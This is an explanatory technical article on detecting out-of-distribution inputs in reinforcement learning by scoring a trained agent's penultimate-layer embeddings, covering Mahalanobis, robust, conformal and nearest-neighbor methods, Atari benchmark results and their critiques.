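# Novelty detection from the internal features of trained policy and value networks

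## What is novelty detection from a network's own features?

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input resembles the data a system learned from. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, and its designers can train it only under a limited range of conditions. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) calls a deployment out-of-distribution (OOD) when any component of the loop between agent and environment differs from the training setup. A failing sensor, a jammed motor or a change in the physics would each qualify.

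The agent keeps acting in an unfamiliar situation because its neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf's position has changed. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, which creates more unfamiliar situations. An early alarm could let a person or a more cautious policy take over.

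Novelty detection from a network's own features takes the internal numbers that the agent's network computes on the way to an action and compares them with the numbers the same network produced under training conditions. A monitor could instead examine the raw camera image or use a separate model of how the world normally moves.

### Policy networks and value networks

A policy network maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. A value network estimates how much reward the agent will collect in future, usually with distant rewards discounted. At the common discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately.

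Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a policy network, or actor, and a value network, or critic. The actor chooses actions for a number of steps, and the critic predicts the reward to come from each state. Training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO's own contribution is to limit these changes. Once an action's probability has moved about 20% from its old value in the favored direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. A finished agent needs only the actor to choose actions, but the critic remains available, so a monitor can read it too.

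The policy and value networks may share layers. In their simulated-robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues kept the two separate and gave the policy two hidden layers of 64 units. If the networks do share layers, a single training objective has to combine the policy term, the value error and, optionally, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Sharing is common when the observations are images. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a drawback of sharing, which is that the same layers must serve several objectives whose gradients can differ in size and direction. Shared layers give a monitor one set of features to read, used for both the policy and the value estimate, while separate networks give it two sets that may have retained quite different information.

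*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. A DQN has no actor, and the agent picks the action with the largest Q-value. Training moves each Q-value toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state.

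### Where the embedding comes from

The Atari version of the DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues describe layer by layer, shows where a monitor can read the network's internal features. The input is the last four frames of the game, converted to grayscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce these to 3,136. A fully connected layer reduces them to 512, from which a final linear layer computes the Q-values.

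The 512 activations in the penultimate layer are the embedding. Write them as a vector f(s) for an observation s. Each Q-value is then a weighted sum of the entries of f(s) plus a constant:

Q(s, a) = w_a · f(s) + b_a

The network of a PPO agent with discrete actions ends in the same way, except that a softmax function converts the weighted sums into probabilities. In *PPO Experiment with Atari Breakout*, an annotated implementation, a single 512-unit layer feeds four action scores and one value estimate. The width of 512 is a convention, and the network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the original DQN paper, had 256 units at the same point.

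### The detection recipe

Most of the methods follow one procedure, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) illustrate in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran trained PPO agents on six Atari games and stored the penultimate-layer vector for each observation as a reference set. For their main tests, they compressed each vector from 512 numbers to 50 and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the vectors for each action. They then gave each new observation a novelty score, in this case its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread) to the closest of those distributions, and counted it as an outlier if the score exceeded a fixed threshold. The 2024 journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tests to classical control problems and driving.

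The novelty score can also be computed in other ways, such as by measuring the distance to the nearest stored embeddings. Another option is dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the outputs vary. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) tried this on a value network in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Novelty detection from internal features is still used for robots. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes a robot policy's observation embeddings from a few successful runs and trains a small network on them to copy the outputs of a second network with frozen random weights. A large copying error later signals an unfamiliar embedding.

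The threshold is usually a high percentile of the scores on normal data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the 99th percentile, though its score comes from a diffusion model rather than an agent's features. It is good practice to compute the percentile on normal runs that were not used to fit the score, as Mittag and colleagues do. Scores tend to be lower on the data used to fit them, so a threshold computed from that data would be too low.

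Müller and colleagues criticize the 2021 version of this work as running a traditional anomaly detector on a dataset of feature vectors, with the reinforcement learning agent only as a source of data. They have a point, because the method scores each observation alone, without using earlier observations or the agent's most recent action.

### AUROC, false alarms and the trouble with thresholds

Two measures recur throughout this literature. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It equals 1 when every novel input scores higher than every normal one, and 0.5 when the score carries no information. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, its results can differ sharply from those of measures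 that do.

Suppose five normal inputs score 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and five novel inputs score 27, 31, 33, 35 and 38. There are 25 ways to pair a novel input with a normal one, and the novel input scores higher in 24 of them. The AUROC is 0.96. Now fix a threshold:

| Threshold | Novel inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50% |
| 30 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |
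| 40 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% |

The score is the same in all three rows. With a cutoff of 15 or 40, its accuracy is close to chance, and someone who saw only the accuracy might well discard it. The same problem affects the results of Zhang and colleagues, who report accuracy on test sets that were half outliers, using a threshold taken from a statistical formula. Their plain Mahalanobis detector was 50.3% accurate when they showed a Breakout agent screens from Space Invaders. That result could come from a useless score or from a decent score with the cutoff in the wrong place.

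*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) shows the opposite case. The benchmark is built around a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. One of its detectors, a learned model of the environment's dynamics, reached an AUROC of 0.927 when the experimenters abruptly scaled up the craft's movements. But its alarm threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and the alarm came on average 297 steps after the change, when only 334 steps had remained in the episode (a run with no alarm counted as the full 334). A lower threshold would have produced more false alarms. At a setting that caught 95% of the altered steps, the detector also flagged 17% of normal ones. Choosing that setting in advance requires examples of the novelty, which Müller and colleagues assume are scarce or impossible to get.

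Even a small false-alarm rate adds up for an agent that acts many times a minute. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, a normal 500-step landing will set off about five false alarms, and operators who hear that many per landing start to ignore them.

Novelty scores drift over an episode even when nothing unusual happens, and this can inflate AUROC. Mittag and colleagues took clean landings and labeled the later steps "novel" although nothing had changed, and one of their eight detectors still reached an AUROC of 0.812. They correct for this by comparing each altered step with the same time step in an unaltered run. Older results often lack this control, so some of them are probably too high.

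### What can change, and whether it matters

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the environment's dynamics (such as camera noise), from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics (such as a change in gravity). Their scheme does not cover changes to the task, meaning changes in what earns reward.

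A further distinction cuts across all of these. A task-relevant shift alters which action is best or how much reward the agent will get. A nuisance change alters neither. An imaginary self-driving car can supply an example of each combination:

| What changes | Task-relevant | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Mud on the lens hides the lane markings | The billboards are a new color |
| Dynamics | The brakes lose half their power | Roadside trees sway more than before |
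| Task | The passenger wants a different exit | A new fine applies on a road the car never takes |

People disagree about whether a monitor should flag the right-hand column at all. The rows are less open to dispute, because they determine what a score on single observations can detect. For example, if nothing in the camera image shows where the passenger wants to go, changing the destination doesn't change the embedding.

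Detectors can pick up a change in dynamics only through its consequences. When Mittag and colleagues made the spacecraft's engine controls stick, their best detector was one that looks for unusual states and ignores actions (AUROC 0.919), since the wrong thrust soon carried the craft to places the trained agent seldom visited. Delayed observations were much harder to detect. Each reading was up to ten steps old but ordinary in itself, and the best AUROC from any detector was 0.697. These detectors worked on the craft's raw state, which is eight numbers for position, speed, tilt and leg contact. An embedding of these numbers would not make a delayed reading look more unusual.

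### The case for the agent's own features, and the doubt

This approach is appealing largely because it is convenient. The network already computes f(s) in order to act, so you don't need to design and train a second deep model, and you can fit the detector after the agent is trained. The extra computation is small. For the Atari network above, a Mahalanobis score with one 512-by-512 matrix needs roughly 262,000 multiplications, under 3% of the about 9.3 million that the network itself needs.

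The time saved by not running a separate model can be overstated. Mittag and colleagues' pair of small dynamics networks took 1.7 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for a well-known ensemble of dynamics models. For image observations, they first reduced the pixels to a smaller input with a fixed random projection. A monitor that uses the network's own features also needs access to its activations, which Müller and colleagues note a robot manufacturer may refuse to give.

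The number of pixels that change is a poor guide to how much the change matters. A shadow across the road changes thousands of pixels, while a distant pedestrian changes a handful. Everything in the image that affects a DQN's choice of action has to pass through the embedding, so a distance measured there will hopefully be large when something the agent depends on has changed and small when only the scenery has.

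That hope depends on features that nobody trained for novelty detection. The DQN's training objective measures only the gap between a Q-value and its target, so it neither penalizes nor rewards the network for dropping the color of the sky. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) warns that layers trained only on policy and value objectives can end up with suboptimal representations of the state, particularly in environments that generate new levels by algorithm. This may reduce the agent's reward, but it is more serious for the monitor, because two observations with the same embedding get the same score whatever distance or threshold one picks. Müller and colleagues add that researchers often improve an agent's generalization by deliberately making it insensitive to whatever the task does not require, and they leave open whether such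 an agent can still detect that its situation is new.

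## How does Mahalanobis distance work on policy features, and what has it caught?

Straight-line distance weights all 512 entries of an embedding equally, which suits policy features badly. A trained network's activations usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and many of them rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance accounts for both by measuring each deviation relative to the spread of the normal data in that direction. Lee and colleagues proposed using it on image classifier features in 2018, with one Gaussian for each class of image. Zhang and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning by treating the agent's actions as the classes, and they call the method MDX in the 2024 version of their work.

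### From embeddings to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent under normal conditions. For each observation s, store the penultimate-layer embedding f(s) and the action c that the agent took.
2. Compress the embeddings from 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest.
3. For each action c, compute the mean μ_c of its embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ_c. The matrix records how much each of the 50 numbers varies and how each pair varies together.
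4. For a new observation, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every action's mean and keep the smallest.
5. Raise an alarm if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which is 67.5 for an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are:

d_c(s) = (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

M(s) = the minimum of d_c(s) over all actions c

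alarm if M(s) > χ²₅₀(1 − α), where α is the intended false-alarm rate

An embedding counts as normal if it resembles the usual embeddings for any action, whichever action the agent picks for the new observation. Grouping embeddings by action requires a short list of discrete actions, which a robot arm with continuously adjustable motors doesn't have. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance without action groups, measuring it in a separately learned representation of a physical system.

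A two-dimensional example with a single action shows what the covariance does. Suppose the normal embeddings have mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.01 along the second, and no correlation. A new point at (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25. A point at (0, 0.5) scores 0.5²/0.01 = 25, because the standard deviation on the second axis is only 0.1, which puts the point five standard deviations from the mean. The 5% threshold in two dimensions is 5.99, so the detector flags (0, 0.5) and passes (3, 0), even though (3, 0) is farther from the mean in straight-line distance.

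If PCA compresses the same data to one dimension before scoring, it keeps the first axis, which accounts for 99.75% of the variance, and drops the second. The point (0, 0.5) then lands on the mean and scores 0, the lowest possible score. The point (3, 0) still scores 2.25, below the one-dimensional threshold of 3.84, so the detector flags neither point.

Keeping only 50 of 512 dimensions carries the same risk. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions on three of their games, accuracy tended to rise as they kept more, except for a slight decline on two kinds of outlier in Breakout. They concluded, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had in 2020, that the low-variance directions hold useful information. Compression still has practical advantages. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, against 1,275 for 50 features, and an action the agent rarely takes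 may not provide enough data to estimate the larger matrix. The robust variant described below is also slow in high dimensions.

### Does the chi-squared threshold deliver its false-alarm rate?

If the embeddings for an action follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance from their mean is the sum of the squares of 50 independent standard normal variables. It therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so it averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 one time in twenty.

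In their Proposition 1, Zhang and colleagues state that the final score M(s) has this distribution too. A threshold of 67.5 would then produce a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Their proof derives the result for the distance to one action's mean and then extends it to the minimum over all actions "without loss of generality". The extension doesn't hold. The minimum can never exceed the distance to the state's own action, and it is often smaller, so what follows from the Gaussian assumption is an inequality:

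P(M(s) > threshold) ≤ P(d_own(s) > threshold) = α

The false alarm rate can be well below the chosen significance level. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional and there are two actions, whose embeddings have means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1. At the 5% level, an embedding sets off an alarm only if it lies more than 1.96 from both means, which means below −1.96 or above 2.96. About 2.7% of normal states do this. If the means were far apart, the rate would be nearly 5%. Partial overlap seems likely in practice, because a PPO agent that is close to indifferent between two actions picks between them at random, so similar embeddings end up in both groups.

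A false-alarm rate below the intended one means that the cutoff is higher than necessary, so the detector will miss some novel inputs that a lower cutoff would catch. The bound also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Networks of this type usually set negative activations to zero, so the raw features have a spike at zero that no Gaussian has. Mixing 512 of them into 50 principal components smooths this out to some extent, and the Atari results below give some evidence of how much.

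### The robust and conformal variants

A few outliers in the reference set can inflate the covariance estimate enough to escape detection. For example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a variance of 1,902.5, so the value 100 scores only 78²/1,902.5 = 3.2, below the one-dimensional threshold of 3.84.

The robust variant replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator that goes back to Rousseeuw's work in the 1980s. It looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the subset that fills the smallest volume, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. With a subset size of four, the example reduces to 1, 2, 3 and 4, with mean 2.5 and variance 1.67. The value 100 then scores about 5,700. (Implementations normally rescale the covariance afterwards, since a tight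 subset understates the spread of the full data.)

The 2024 version adds a conformal variant, which drops the Gaussian assumption. In its common form, conformal inference scores a set of normal observations that were not used to fit the means and covariances, then takes the threshold from the sorted scores. With 999 scores and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest. A new normal observation's score will exceed it at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is the percentile rule that most detectors already use, with a small correction for sample size and a proof that the false-alarm rate stays within the intended limit.

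The proof assumes that the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control* (2023) states this condition when it applies conformal methods to simulated driving and a four-legged robot. Frames from a game don't meet it, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. As a result, 999 frames from two episodes hold far less information about normal play than 999 frames from 999 episodes, and the actual false-alarm rate may be far from 5%. Sampling across many episodes reduces the problem. No choice of threshold, conformal or otherwise, changes how the detector ranks observations, so a novel frame that scores lower than most normal ones will stay undetected.

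### Results on six Atari games

The 2021 experiments used one PPO agent for each of six games. Breakout, Asterix and Space Invaders have almost static backgrounds, while the backgrounds in Enduro, Fishing Derby and Tutankham change a lot. Half the test states were normal, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The abnormal half had random noise added to the pixels, had small adversarial perturbations computed from the agent's own gradients, or came from a different game.

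Adversarial perturbations were the easiest to detect. Across the six games and two strengths per game, the plain Mahalanobis score was between 88.3% and 99.8% accurate and the robust score between 90.8% and 99.3%. The two scores differed much more on random noise, where the plain score's accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 74.3% and the robust score's from 63.2% to 99.2%. On Breakout, doubling the noise's standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.04 raised the plain score's accuracy from 51.6% to 63.3% and the robust score's from 63.2% to 88.5%.

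The frames from other games gave the most uneven results:

| Agent trained on | Abnormal frames from | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| Asterix | Breakout | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| Asterix | Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 51.1% | 80.5% |
| Space Invaders | Asterix | 50.5% | 97.4% |
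| Enduro | Fishing Derby | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | Tutankham | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| Fishing Derby | Enduro | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Fishing Derby | Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Tutankham | Fishing Derby | 75.5% | 94.7% |

The plain score was within about one percentage point of chance in eight of the twelve pairings. The robust score exceeded 80% in ten of the twelve, but it failed on the Asterix agent with Space Invaders frames and did poorly on the Fishing Derby agent with Tutankham frames.

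An adversarial perturbation too small to notice is easier to catch than a screen from the wrong game, probably because a successful attack has to move the embedding. The attack aims to change the agent's output, which is a simple function of the embedding. By contrast, nothing in training on Breakout forces the network to produce unusual activations for a Space Invaders screen. The results also depend on which game the agent was trained on. The plain score was 99.1% accurate when the Tutankham agent received Enduro frames, but 56.2% accurate when the Enduro agent received Tutankham frames.

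Zhang and colleagues conclude that the covariance is useful because all the Mahalanobis scores beat the Euclidean ones. That is mostly true of their results, but there are exceptions. On the Breakout agent with Asterix frames, for example, plain Euclidean distance was 56.8% accurate against 50.4% for the plain Mahalanobis score. The comparison also favors Mahalanobis distance, because the Euclidean detector used the same chi-squared threshold. That threshold is right for raw distances only if every feature has a variance of 1, so it was bound to be wrong for most networks. Another baseline used a single covariance matrix for all actions, as Lee and colleagues had done for images. It was usually slightly less accurate than using separate matrices, and much less accurate on the Enduro agent with Fishing Derby frames (59.4% against 78.4%).

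### What accuracy at one threshold can show

On a test set that is half abnormal, accuracy depends only on the difference between two rates:

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

An accuracy of 50.4% therefore means that the plain score flagged Asterix frames only 0.8 percentage points more often than normal Breakout frames. Other results for the same agent put its false-alarm rate at no more than about 3%, so it flagged perhaps 4% of the Asterix frames, and its accuracy was near chance because it rarely flagged anything. The robust score's 46.4% on the Asterix agent is worse than chance, meaning that it flagged Space Invaders frames 7.2 points less often than normal ones.

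The formula can also be used to check the chi-squared threshold. On the Enduro agent, the robust detector was 95.9% accurate in five of the six outlier conditions, which included strong noise, both strengths of adversarial perturbation and frames from two different games. Because accuracy was the same on such different inputs, the detector most likely caught every abnormal state and made errors only through false alarms. If so, its false-alarm rate was 8.2%, compared with an intended 5%. At 15 decisions a second, a typical rate for Atari agents, that is more than one false alarm per second. Similar repeated accuracy figures suggest a false-alarm rate of about 10% for the Asterix agent and under 2% for the Fishing Derby agent.

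Changing the intended false-alarm rate hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with intended rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which correspond to thresholds of 76.2, 67.5 and 63.2. On the Enduro agent, the robust detector's implied false-alarm rate rose only from about 7% to about 8.4% across that range. If the features were Gaussian, at most 1% of normal frames could score above 76.2, so a minority of ordinary Enduro frames evidently lie far outside the distribution that the robust estimate describes. The plain detector's implied rate on the same agent stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%, which is consistent with the inequality above but far below the 10% intended at the loosest setting.

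These false-alarm rates may help explain why the robust variant does so well. Its covariance comes from a compact subset of the normal frames, so it tends to be smaller when the data have long tails, and a smaller covariance makes every score larger. Raising all the scores has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Some of the jump from 50.4% to 90.6% on Breakout could therefore have occurred without the detector ranking novel frames any higher relative to normal ones. Surprisingly, the robust score gained most with a perfectly clean reference set, where it had no contamination to resist. Comparing AUROC would distinguish better ranking from larger scores, since rescaling the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

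Some evidence suggests that the ranking improved as well. Zhang and colleagues plotted the distances of 250 clean Breakout states and 50 of each outlier type for one action, and the robust estimate separated the groups more. They first reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualization method that distorts distances, so the plot is only suggestive. Similar plots showed negligible benefit for the Asterix agent with frames from other games and for the Space Invaders agent with Breakout frames. They guess that PPO learns informative features on Breakout because it masters the game, and less meaningful features on the other two because it plays them less well. If they are right, this kind of monitor is least reliable on the agents that most need one. But the robust score did well on the Asterix agent with Breakout frames, which doesn't quite fit their guess.

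Comparing accuracy at the three thresholds can sometimes distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a poor score. When the Fishing Derby agent received Enduro frames, the robust detector's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 91.4% to 96.3% as the threshold fell, so many of the novel frames scored in the narrow band between 63 and 76. The plain detector's accuracy also rose, from 59.4% to 76.7%, when the Enduro agent received Fishing Derby frames. But when the Breakout agent received Asterix frames, the plain detector's accuracy stayed between 50.4% and 50.6% at all three thresholds. A much lower threshold might still have worked there.

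Some figures also vary a lot between the paper's own tables, which is another reason for caution. For the Fishing Derby agent with Tutankham frames, the robust detector scores 62.0% in the main results and 88.5% in the fuller results, at the same nominal settings. The tables agree more closely for most pairings, but a ten-point difference between two detectors in a single cell doesn't mean much.

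### When the reference set is not clean

The robust estimate is meant to handle contaminated data, and Zhang and colleagues tested it by mixing abnormal states into the data used for fitting. It performed very well against adversarial perturbations. With the weakest perturbation on Enduro, replacing 10% of the reference set cut the plain score's accuracy from 99.4% to 66.2%, while the robust score's accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.7%.

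Frames from other games, however, could sharply reduce accuracy. The robust detector's accuracy on the Breakout agent fell from 87.9% to 48.3% when 1% of the reference set came from Asterix. On the Asterix agent, it fell from 94.7% to 45.1% when 1% came from Breakout. The Tutankham agent's detector barely changed, and was still 95.6% accurate when 10% of its reference set came from Fishing Derby.

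An estimator that discards outliers should tolerate 1% of them, and the grouping by action may explain why this one does not. A network may respond to nearly all screens from a strange game with the same action, which would put nearly all the contamination in one group. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stored frames are foreign and the agent responds to all 10 with an action it otherwise took 20 times. A third of that action's group is now foreign, and because the final score is the minimum over actions, one contaminated group is enough for similar frames to go undetected. Anyone using the method could test this conjecture by counting the suspicious frames in each action's group.

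This matters for a deployed monitor because real logs of "normal" operation often include some abnormal moments. If a sensor failed for a few minutes during data collection, the detector could later classify the same failure as normal.

### Control, driving and detection during training

Zhang and colleagues report that the framework was also effective on the control and driving tasks in the 2024 version. This usefully broadens the evidence, since driving is much closer to the settings where people want such monitors. However, the outliers are still limited to random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states.

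The detector also ran during training, to discard corrupted experience before it could distort the policy. PPO collected data from eight parallel copies of a game, four of which gave corrupted observations. The first half of training was clean and provided the detector's initial means and covariances. After that, the detector kept re-estimating them from recent data, because the features change as the network learns. A second detector, fitted to the states the first had flagged, checked the first one's results, and a random choice settled any disagreement. If half the states in a stretch of play looked abnormal, the whole stretch counted as an outlier.

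Mahalanobis distance had a smaller advantage while agents were still training. In some conditions neither variant beat a simpler score that scales each feature by its own variance and ignores correlations, perhaps because covariance estimates are noisy while the network is changing. The plain variant sometimes beat the robust one, which was limited to 50 dimensions while the others used all 512. Better detection improved the agents' game scores only slightly. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from monitoring finished agents.

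### Are these tests about reinforcement learning at all?

Müller and colleagues call the 2021 experiments ordinary anomaly detection in disguise, objecting to the scoring of single observations and to all three kinds of outlier. Noise is easy to simulate, and reliable methods exist for training networks to withstand it. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to be able to both alter the agent's observations directly and compute gradients through its network. A frame from another game looks so different that a pretrained computer vision model could very likely detect it without using the agent.

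They would prefer anomalies that belong in the agent's world, such as road workers who appear only occasionally or a traffic sign the agent never saw in training. They also want conditions to drift over time, and detectors to be judged partly on how few steps they need to raise an alarm. Changes to the agent's body or the physics of its environment seem to them a more realistic place to start, and researchers already use such changes to study generalization.

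The Atari tests cover only unfamiliar observations. They show a Breakout agent frames from Asterix, which it would never see in real use. Because the tests present a collection of states rather than a running game, the agent's actions also don't affect what it sees next. A detector that recognizes Asterix frames may well miss a Breakout paddle that responds a fraction of a second late, and the accuracies reported in 2021 don't measure that. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) explicitly distinguishes an agent that reaches states it met too rarely in training from one whose environment now behaves differently.

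The results are harder to reconcile with the objection that the tests are too easy. At its standard threshold, the plain Mahalanobis score failed to tell Breakout from Space Invaders, which it should have managed if the task were simple pattern recognition. This suggests that features learned for choosing actions can make an obvious visual difference hard to detect. The method is still open to the objection, because if a general-purpose vision model would do better, as Müller and colleagues expect, then reusing the agent's features is convenient but makes detection worse. The 2021 comparison can't show how much worse, because every baseline in it used the same policy features.

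Their complaint about single observations also suggests an improvement that needs no new features: counting alarms over many frames, since a real change usually lasts. Suppose a detector flags 2% of frames before a change and 20% after it. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be only 59%. Over 50 consecutive frames, however, it would produce about one alarm before the change and ten after it, so requiring, say, five alarms in 50 frames would usually tell the two apart. The real gain would be smaller than this calculation implies, because neighboring frames resemble each other and alarms therefore arrive in clusters. The required number of alarms would have to be set using complete normal episodes.

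## How do nearest-neighbor and one-class scores work on an agent's embedding?

Mahalanobis distance treats the normal embeddings for each action as a single Gaussian. A nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about their shape. It keeps the stored embeddings and measures how far a new one lies from the closest of them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, worked out the details for image classifiers. They scale every embedding to length 1 and take the distance to the k-th closest one in the reference set:

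z(s) = f(s) / ‖f(s)‖

r_k(s) = distance from z(s) to the k-th closest stored z

alarm if r_k(s) > threshold

### When does it beat a Gaussian?

Suppose half of the normal embeddings lie in a tight cluster around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction inside a cluster. The mean of all the data is (0, 0), and the variance is about 25 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. A novel point at the origin has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, while the normal embeddings average 2. The Gaussian therefore ranks the novel point as more normal than any real data, and no threshold can fix that. But the point lies about 5 units from every stored embedding, and normal points usually have neighbors within a small fraction of a unit, so a nearest-neighbor score catches it easily. (This example uses raw distances, without scaling to length 1.)

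Fitting one Gaussian per action, as Zhang and colleagues do, partly solves this problem. If the agent brakes in one cluster and accelerates in the other, each action's Gaussian has a variance of 0.01, and the origin scores 25/0.01 = 2,500 against both. The problem returns when one action spans several clusters. For example, a car might hold its speed both on an open road and in a tunnel, and the Gaussian for that action would again be centered in the empty space between clusters.

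Like other straight-line distances, nearest-neighbor distance barely changes when an input shifts in a low-variance direction. For example, an embedding might have 100 features with a standard deviation of 1 and one feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a novel input shifts the low-variance feature by 1, or 100 standard deviations, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from about 101 to about 10,100. The same shift adds only 1 to the squared straight-line distance, which is about 200 between two random normal embeddings. This kind of case is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that low-variance directions hold useful information in Atari agents.

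The evidence from images mostly favors nearest neighbors. Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis scores on the same networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the nearest-neighbor score missed 29% of novel images on average, meaning it accepted them as normal, and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%. The Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five sets of novel images, but it missed 68% and 84% on the other two, which made its average worse. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the nearest-neighbor score missed 55% and the Mahalanobis score missed 87%. Sun and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the embeddings within each class, which rejected the assumption that they are Gaussian.

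### The choices that govern the score

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A small k makes the score vulnerable to contamination. With k = 1, a single foreign frame in the reference set makes every similar frame look familiar, whereas with k = 50 it takes fifty of them. A large k makes rare but normal situations look novel, because a junction that appears in only 30 stored frames doesn't have 50 close neighbors. An agent's frames also come in sequences, so the 50 nearest embeddings may all come from the same few seconds of one episode, and k = 50 then gives little more protection than k = 1. Counting at most one neighbor per episode would fix this.

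On ImageNet, the best version of the detector missed 38% of novel images with embeddings scaled to length 1, and nearly all of them without scaling. Scaling helps because familiar images tend to produce longer embeddings than novel ones. Suppose a normal embedding and its nearest stored neighbor both have length 10 and are 60 degrees apart. A novel embedding has length 2, and its nearest neighbor has length 10 and is 80 degrees away. The raw distances are 10 and 9.85, so the novel input looks slightly more normal. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the novel input correctly looks less normal.

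It is not yet known whether agents' features follow the same pattern. Scaling embeddings to unit length also discards their original length, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) become the same point. In a DQN, the embedding's length affects the size of the Q-values, so a sudden change in length could itself be a sign of novelty.

Search time and memory use grow with the reference set. Comparing a 512-number embedding with 100,000 stored ones takes about 51 million multiplications, more than five times what the Atari network uses to choose an action, and storing the set takes about 205 megabytes. Approximate search or a smaller set reduces the time. On ImageNet, a random 1% of the training images worked almost as well as all of them (39.2% of novel images missed, against 38.5%), provided that k shrank in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. For an agent, random sampling could remove rare situations. If a situation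 fills 30 of 100,000 frames, a 1% sample would include, on average, 0.3 of those frames.

The threshold is typically the 95th percentile of scores on normal data. Setting it on held-out episodes matters even more for nearest-neighbor scores than for a Gaussian, because a stored embedding is its own nearest neighbor at distance zero, and the next frame of the same episode is almost as close.

### DR-MPC: a robot among pedestrians

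*DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) applies a nearest-neighbor score to a wheeled robot that learns to follow a path through a crowd. The robot's policy blends a conventional path-tracking controller with learned actions for avoiding people. A state counts as familiar if at least 100 states (k = 100) in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns, lie within a threshold distance of it in the agent's own latent space. The threshold is the average distance between the embeddings of successive states.

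This rule adapts to the scale of the features, which is useful while they are still changing. It doesn't set a false-alarm rate directly. Han and colleagues instead chose k so that more than 95% of states would count as familiar by the end of training. The threshold also depends on how often the robot records states, because more frequent recording would bring successive embeddings closer together and lower it.

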